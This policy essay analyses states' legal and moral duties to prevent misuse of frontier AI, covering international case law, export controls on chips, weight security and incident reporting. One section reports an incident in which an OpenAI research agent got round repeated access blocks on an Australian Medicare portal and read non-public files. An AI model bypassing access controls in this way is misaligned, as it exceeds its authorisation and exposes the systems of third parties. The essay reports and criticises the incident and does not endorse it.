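In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that Serbia had not committed this genocide or been complicit in it, but had broken its duty to prevent it. Serbia's government had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide. The Court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, and that what this requires depends above all on how much influence the state has over the people likely to commit it.

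The United States may have no influence over a group in a distant laboratory, but it has a great deal over the company whose model the group uses. Applying the judgment to Alder would mean extending it from influence over the wrongdoer to influence over the supplier. That seems reasonable, since controlling the supplier may be the only practical way to stop the group, but the Court didn't decide that question. The Court also limited its ruling to genocide and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent other people's crimes.

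Under its reasoning, a state can't excuse inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states' combined efforts might have succeeded. American officials therefore couldn't justify doing nothing about Alder by arguing that a Chinese model would soon match it, and Chinese officials couldn't justify doing nothing about a Chinese model by arguing that an American one would.

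The Court's 2025 opinion on climate change supports this. According to a University of Auckland commentary, even an activity that is "insignificant in isolation" can trigger the duty to prevent harm, and the standard for climate change is "stringent" due diligence. The Court also expected more of states with greater means, without excusing poorer ones altogether. The International Law Commission had earlier taken a similar view and added that the company running a dangerous activity should bear the cost of prevention. For AI, a duty that depends on a state's means would place the heaviest demands on the United States and China.

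How much a state must spend depends on the size of the danger, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses Alder to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Safeguards that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save an expected 500 lives a year, at $400,000 each. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the safeguards would be well worth the money. But if the deaths were spread evenly around the world, only about 20 of those 500 people would be American. A government that counted only American lives would be paying $10 million for each and might reasonably hesitate, so a duty to other states could change its decision.

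If the chance were one in a million, the same safeguards would cost $400 million per life saved, and few people would call them reasonable. The argument is therefore strongest for cheap measures, such as requiring several people to approve any copying of the weights, and much weaker for data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

### Which of these rules bind

A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law binds states generally, because they follow certain rules and accept them as law. The sources behind due diligence differ a good deal in force:

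| Source | What it asks of states | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter, 1941 | Prevent serious injury by fumes abroad | The award bound only the United States and Canada, but the wider rule against cross-border harm is now custom |
| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Don't knowingly let others use your territory against other states' rights | The judgment bound only Britain and Albania, but the principle is custom |
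| Bosnia Genocide, 2007 | Use all reasonable means to prevent genocide | The Genocide Convention binds its parties, for genocide only |
| Articles on prevention, 2001 | Authorise, monitor and regulate hazardous activities | Not a treaty; binding only where they reflect custom |
| UN cyberspace norms, 2015 | Don't knowingly let others use your territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace | Voluntary |
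| Climate opinion, 2025 | Take stringent care to protect the climate | Advisory, though it interprets binding law |

States have been slow to turn the 2001 articles into a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023) writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them.

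The 2015 norm sounds closest to the misuse of AI, but it covers only "internationally wrongful acts", meaning breaches of international law by states, which normally excludes a criminal gang's hacking. According to Coco and Dias, the Corfu Channel principle does cover private wrongdoers, and Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, said in 2021 that states' practice had not yet established a specific binding rule.

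Scholars who have applied these rules to AI mostly conclude that states already have a duty. Coco and Dias think both the Corfu Channel principle and the rule against cross-border harm require care in developing and deploying AI. Druzin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the right to life. They add that human rights law places no direct duty on companies, so the state has to regulate them. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that harmful AI systems won't stay within one jurisdiction and proposes an international agency to coordinate states' controls.

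These arguments concern how old rules should apply, and no ruling on a misused model has yet confirmed them. The human rights argument is also weakest for the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The United States denies that the main treaty on civil and political rights protects people outside its territory, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, but a victim state would still struggle to get a judgment. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the victim would need the consent of the state it was suing or a treaty that gave the Court power over the dispute.

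### Causing, benefiting and being able

A duty that no court can enforce may still be a moral one. The philosopher David Miller's essay *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) asks who should put right a bad situation when several people or states could. It considers who caused the situation, who was morally at fault, who is able to help, and who shares a community with the victims. A later book by Miller adds who benefited. Miller thought no single test was enough, because judging by ability alone would always leave careful people to fix problems that careless people caused, and judging by causation alone could give the duty to somebody unable to help.

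Miller proposed weighing all the connections. Someone with several strong ones has the clearest responsibility. Miller wrote mainly about people already in need, but the same reasoning can apply to harm that hasn't happened yet.

The home state of Alder's developer has at least three connections to the danger. It helps create the danger by hosting the company. It benefits from the company's taxes and from the strategic advantage of having the best models. It can also reduce the danger by inspecting the company and ordering it to improve its security. A rich state with no frontier developer might be able to help with outbreak surveillance, but its connection to the danger would be weaker.

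Benefit is the least decisive of the three. Alder's foreign customers benefit too, and a hospital in Kenya isn't responsible for an epidemic just because it uses Alder to read scans. Benefit is a better reason to share costs than to assign blame. It matters most when a state keeps the gains at home while people abroad bear much of the risk, especially if they have no access to the model.

### The wrongdoer in between

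The main objection is that the group, not Alder's developer, starts the epidemic. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this distinction in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation to do harm, we don't usually say that the people who created the situation caused the harm. For example, we don't usually say that a shop caused a murder by selling the killer a kitchen knife. If a state had to answer for whatever criminals did with its companies' products, it would also have to answer for crimes committed with the help of chemistry textbooks and telephones.

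This is a good reason not to treat the home state as if it had released the virus itself. But a person can be responsible for failing to take precautions without being responsible for everything that follows. In 1970, Britain's highest court considered a case in which young offenders slipped away while their guards slept and damaged a yacht. It held that the government could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, even though the offenders had acted freely, because the guards were there to stop them.

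The Bosnia judgment draws the same distinction for states. A state is complicit only if it gives help while fully aware of the crime, but it can break its duty to prevent genocide by failing to act on a serious danger. The remedies also differ. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had broken its duty, but no compensation, because nobody could show with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre.

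Victims of a misused model would face the same problem. They would have to show that the group could not have succeeded without Alder, even by using a rival's model. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, adds that the complex inner workings of machine-learning systems create new legal difficulties. In cases of misuse, though, how Alder produced its advice probably matters less than whether the group needed that advice to succeed.

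Whether the comparison with textbooks holds depends on how much the product helps and how much control the supplier keeps. A textbook gives every reader the same general knowledge, and its publisher can't see who is using it for what. Alder can work out why a particular experiment failed, and its developer can withhold that help. The more specific the help and the easier it is to withhold, the less the wrongdoer's free choice excuses the supplier and the state that regulates it. The objection is much stronger when the help is general and the supplier has lost control.

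### The duty in four cases

The duty is clearest when the group is a paying customer abroad. Alder's answers come from the developer's servers, the developer can stop them at any moment, and filters and account bans cost little compared with a pandemic. If the servers are in a third country, that country shares the duty, because the International Law Commission expects every state with jurisdiction over an activity to act. The International Court of Justice limits the duty to prevent genocide to what international law allows. The same limit should apply here, so states would have to respect the right to privacy. A state could require safeguards and check that they work without having officials read people's conversations. If Alder's filters failed for a week despite regular inspections, the state would probably not be at fault. If they failed for eleven months, as Anthropic's did on its contractors'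 platforms, and the state had never required anyone to check, the victims would have a much better case against it.

When weights are stolen, the developer and its home state are victims too. But theft is foreseeable, since the leading companies admit that they can't stop the strongest states. The home state should therefore require security in proportion to the danger, though it need not guarantee success against another state's best spies. Once it learns of a theft, it also has a duty to warn other states. Like Albania in the Corfu Channel case, it knows about a danger that others can't see, and a warning takes almost no effort. Other states could then tighten DNA screening or watch for outbreaks. To give that warning, the government has to learn of the theft, but California doesn't require a company to report a theft of weights until somebody has been hurt. Failing to require prompt reports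 is hard to reconcile with due diligence. The thief's state also has a duty to act, because it now hosts the copy or the person who holds it.

When a company distills a copy of another developer's model, two states share the duty to prevent misuse. The original developer's home state can reasonably require the developer to look for mass collection of its model's answers, though even good detection will miss some. The copier's home state has much more control. It can require the copying company to test the new model, add safeguards and monitor users, and if it requires none of these, it can't blame the original developer. American agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns. That knowledge alone wouldn't prove a breach of the Corfu Channel principle, since copying a model against its developer's terms is very different from laying mines. China's responsibility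 would depend more on whether it should have known that the copy was dangerous and could have made it safer.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because every later user makes a free choice, the developer can't intervene, and most users will do nothing wrong. The objection about wrongdoers is therefore strongest after release. Before release, however, a single company makes an irreversible decision that its home state can still influence. Under the 2001 articles, a state would authorise a hazardous activity before it begins. Applied to models, that would justify testing the most capable ones before publication and holding back any that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, but not a general ban on open weights. If the developer can remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data and keep most of the model's usefulness, the state should prefer that to stopping the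 release.

The duty is also weaker if an equally dangerous model is already public, because another copy adds little risk, so the first release of a new dangerous ability matters most. But a state can't excuse itself by assuming that someone else will go first, since every state could do the same.

### Who gets the benefits

Critics of such a duty can reply that it would serve the leading states' interests. Those states could keep the best models for themselves, call this prevention, and leave everyone else dependent on a few foreign companies. The worry is reasonable, since American export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 and governments elsewhere had no say.

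States handled a similar complaint in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. The others must not acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, calls for the fullest possible exchange of the technology, and obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

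In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes something similar for AI. An international agency would monitor safeguards and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. Only states whose frontier regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks chip controls could work because many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

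The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge numbers of chips, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken it. Certification could also shut out a poor state that wanted to comply but couldn't afford a regulator. Unless the leading states helped pay for one, the agreement would create the monopoly its critics fear.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but they still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Given this record, poorer states would have good reason to want guaranteed access to AI from the start rather than a promise to share it later.

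Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear energy. Power stations generally run on uranium far less enriched than a bomb needs, so inspectors can measure the difference. Alder's abilities to help with vaccines and with viruses are in the same weights. A developer can still give vetted foreign laboratories access to Alder through its own service, with safeguards in place. The laboratories then get much of the benefit without holding a copy of the weights that someone could steal or alter, but they depend on a supplier that could cut them off. A treaty could make it harder to cut them off by guaranteeing access to any laboratory that met published conditions.

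The duty supports only restrictions that reduce a serious danger without placing an unreasonable burden on anyone, including people who lose access. It could justify delaying the release of Alder's weights, but not withholding an ordinary translation model from a poor country or blocking a foreign competitor whose models are no more dangerous than those already on sale.

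## How the work is divided between developers, their governments and other states

Preventing misuse of a model like Alder takes several kinds of work, and no company or government can do all of it. Alder's developer can ban customers but has no power to arrest them. The developer's home state can arrest people on its own territory, but it can't update the computers of a hospital in Kenya.

### Seven tasks

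Protecting the weights is mainly the developer's job, because the developer decides who can copy them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly reached about SL3. To go further, companies need things only states have, such as secret intelligence about who is trying to get in. Belfield expects them to rely on their home state's security agencies at SL4 and SL5. If Alder also runs in a rented data centre abroad, the host country's police and counter-intelligence service matter too. So far governments have helped case by case, as US officials did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

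Only whoever runs a model can vet its users, and nobody vets the people who download an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic vet users who want access to their models' most dangerous abilities, but they may know nothing about a small public laboratory in Peru. Peru's health ministry could vouch for the laboratory, and would have to answer for the mistake if the laboratory turned out to be a front.

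Companies and agencies already share some threat intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell one another about attempts to distil their models, and US agencies publish part of what they know. Close allies also get secret warnings, while other countries usually wait for the published version. The gap in sharing between the United States and China is probably the most dangerous, because each country's developers see misuse that could hurt people in the other.

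The United States has the most control over chips because American companies design the best ones, though Taiwan makes most of them and a Dutch company supplies essential machines. Countries that host data centres can inspect the buildings and ask who is renting.

A developer is often the first to know that its model has carried out or assisted an attack. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents to state officials, but not to foreign victims.

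States are responsible for prosecuting attackers, and they depend on one another when the attacker and the victim are in different countries. Neither Russia nor China has joined the main treaty on such cooperation, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and no state is likely to hand over hackers who work for it. It is unclear whom to prosecute when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, because computer crime laws usually require that a person intended to gain access.

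Hardening defences includes fixing old software, screening DNA orders and watching for disease outbreaks. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, but even rich countries neglect them. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses.

| Task | Who can do it | Who does it in late 2026 | Where nobody does |
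|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Developers up to about SL3; developers and states together above that | Developers, with occasional government help | Protection against the strongest states |
| Vetting users | Whoever runs the model; other states could vouch for their own institutions | Leading American developers | Users of downloaded models |
| Sharing threat intelligence | Developers and intelligence agencies | American developers with one another; the US with close allies | Between the US and China; with states outside the alliances |
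| Controlling chips and cloud computing | States that design, make or host chips | Mainly the US | Customers who rent too few chips for the rules to apply |
| Warning victims | Developers, then their home states | Developers, largely when they choose | A firm duty to warn victims abroad |
| Prosecuting attackers | States | States that cooperate with one another | Hackers whom a state protects; break-ins that no person intended |
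| Hardening defences | Every possible target, with help from developers and richer states | Mostly targets that can afford it | Hospitals and agencies that can't |

### An email to a public mailbox

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an internal agent look into public spending on medicine. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent met repeated blocks, found a way round them, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

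The harm was small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had seen combined statistics but nobody's medical records. He was much harsher about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister gave to parliament.

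| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw and told the national cyber security centre | 88 |
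| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese told the public | 97 |

OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 days, and found it while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. A deadline that starts on discovery wouldn't have shortened that delay, though better monitoring might have. The further 29-day delay after OpenAI found the breach is harder to excuse.

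Although the agent took little, the late notice left the server exposed for longer. OpenAI explained in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and Services Australia began fixing it only after reading the email.

Australia lost time too. OpenAI wrote to an address for tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours, and the news took another week to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese reasonably objected to the choice of address, but a government can make such mistakes less likely by giving developers a contact point with staff on duty. The breach also exposed gaps in Australia's own cyber defences (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*), and only Australia could have closed them beforehand.

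An Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, and the government plans AI legislation for 2027. That legislation could set a deadline for warning Australian victims. OpenAI would have reason to meet it because it has customers in Australia. A country where a developer has few customers would have less influence, so a rule in the developer's home state would protect more people.

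### Who heard first about weak encryption

The work is harder to divide when nearly every country is a potential victim. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

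American agencies warned the public on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to newer encryption. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret. Some companies also knew more than the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, saying that the company had received a briefing.

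The US government therefore heard first, at least one close ally and some American companies got private briefings, and most other countries had to rely on the public warning. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long those countries waited.

Much of the secrecy is defensible. Organisations can fix a mathematical weakness in encryption only by replacing the encryption, which can take years, and publishing the method first would help attackers. Governments can also give useful advice without explaining the weakness, because the replacement standards are public and don't have the same flaw. Kenya can follow that advice as well as Britain can, although Britain is further ahead because newer encryption already protects about 70% of its internet traffic. The NCSC told British organisations to act urgently on its existing timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority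 systems.

The NSA's influence over what other countries learn is more worrying. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from a weakness that foreigners haven't dealt with. The US government weighs secrecy against public safety through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, doubts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the process is balanced. Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. Other states would benefit, since they are more likely to trust independent cryptographers than a foreign spy agency.

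The Medicare and encryption cases call for different rules. When one organisation has a flaw it can fix, the developer should tell that organisation directly and within days. When everyone is exposed, the developer's home state should give all governments the same defensive advice on the same day, even if it shares the method with very few.

### Chips, and chips for rent

The United States influences AI abroad mostly through hardware. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its later rules have closed loopholes in the first ones. For example, a 2023 rule required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

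A company could also rent chips abroad without owning any. According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose parent is headquartered there.

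Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to rent 500 H100s at each of two sites to a Chinese developer. If the sites work as one, their 1,000 chips count together and exceed the threshold. The rule also covers chips that a data centre acquired for another purpose. Operators that already provide this much computing have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

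The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that some would end up in China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, which gives Malaysians a reason to doubt that the rule is only about security.

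Officials can attach security conditions to chip sales. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both companies met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, requires testing in the United States before export, and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

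American export rules now contain far more about who may use chips than about who may hold model weights, such as Alder's. A January 2025 rule created an export category for weights, but officials soon decided not to enforce it, and the November rule abolished the category.

### What the controls achieve

The controls seem to slow Chinese developers down. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* in November 2026. A company hoping for looser rules might exaggerate, but the claim fits the shortage of computing power that the think tank CNAS has described.

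Some chips also get past the export controls. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Despite the controls, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 less than four years after the controls began, and the model was only months behind the best American ones.

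None of this does much to stop the group with the rented laboratory. Kimi K3's file would fit in the memory of about 20 H100s, so even a Chinese company could rent enough chips to run about 38 copies before reaching the new threshold. A group with no connection to an embargoed country could rent as many as it could pay for. Chip controls mainly affect which countries can train the strongest models, not who can use a model once it is public. They may also encourage theft and distillation, since a developer that is short of chips gains more by copying others' work.

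### China's answer

China's government considers the controls a misuse of national security arguments to hold back Chinese industry, and it has retaliated. The United States extended some export restrictions to companies' affiliates in September 2025, and the next month China announced new controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. The two governments then agreed to suspend these measures, with the American suspension lasting until 9 November 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*). Trading a control for minerals is hard to justify if the control protects the whole world from misuse, but other countries have less reason to help enforce it if it mainly protects an American lead.

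Chinese regulators also distrust monitoring built into chips. In July 2025 they summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking. NVIDIA denied that the chip had back doors.

China is also planning stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Belfield notes that an earlier draft of a Chinese AI law tied extra scrutiny to the amount of computing power used in training, as the EU's AI Act does.

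People abroad would benefit most if the new standards required testing before a company published a model's weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese equivalent of Alder could comply with these rules at home and still help someone in another country who had downloaded it.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and promised to share AI with developing countries. Its freely downloadable models make the promise believable, but their developers do not monitor how downloaded copies are used. American companies instead offer poorer countries a service that has safeguards, but the supplier can switch the service off.

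### What other states would give and get

Most states have no leading developer and little bargaining power of their own. Proposals for sharing the burden differ a good deal in what they offer these states.

| Arrangement | What it would ask of them | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' group | Accept export conditions they didn't vote on | Chips, if they meet the conditions |
| UN resolution like 1540 | Pass and enforce laws against misuse by private groups | Voluntary help with the cost |
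| International agency with a chip agreement | Regulate frontier AI and admit inspectors | Chips, and a share of research and benefits |
| Allied public-private project | Money, sites or electricity, and shared security rules | Access and some influence for members; no guarantee for others |
| US–China incident channel | Nothing | Nothing, unless the two governments pass warnings on |

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on conditions for exporting nuclear goods and tell one another when they refuse a sale, so a buyer can't simply go to another supplier. A group for AI chips could be much smaller and would not need a treaty, but countries that only buy chips would have no vote in it.

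UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The group planning an epidemic would already be breaking laws that the resolution requires. States must also control related materials, which include technology on national control lists that could help make such weapons. A state that listed the weights of models like Alder could therefore argue that the resolution covers them, but the United States has just removed its own category for weights. A new resolution could settle whether weights are covered, but either the United States or China could veto it.

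Belfield proposes an agency that would certify states' regulation before they could import the best chips. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and later inspecting data centres. Companies would first have to tell their governments how they protect their model weights, and over time these protections could become a stricter common standard. A register would track each advanced chip, with random audits. In one method, inspectors send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an unreported training run, which inspectors can learn without seeing the work. Many small states might accept inspection in return for chips, but China's reaction to the H20 chip suggests that it would resist tracking by an American-made device.

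Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together in heavily guarded facilities. In 2024, Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, so allies could contribute money or spare electricity. A single project would leave fewer copies of the weights to guard, but it would be an exceptionally attractive target for foreign spies, so it would probably need SL5.

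An allied project could not control what Chinese companies publish. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common standards among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments if everyone can verify compliance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei relies too little on an international deal, because making AI safe could take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland is mainly worried about superintelligent AI, but the short lead also matters for misuse, because a Chinese company might publish an equivalent of Alder within months.

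The United States and China have started with a much smaller step, a proposed system for warning each other of AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed it on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House said that both countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported that on 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan.

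Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the American and Chinese governments need to get used to talking before an emergency. A channel between them is also of little use until they agree on what to report. If someone stole Alder's model weights, American officials might suspect China and be reluctant to tell it what they knew.

Other states could ask for a treaty like the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to warn any state that a radioactive release may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China are both parties. Under a similar rule for AI, the US government would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach once it knew, but it would also need a law requiring OpenAI to report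 such breaches promptly.
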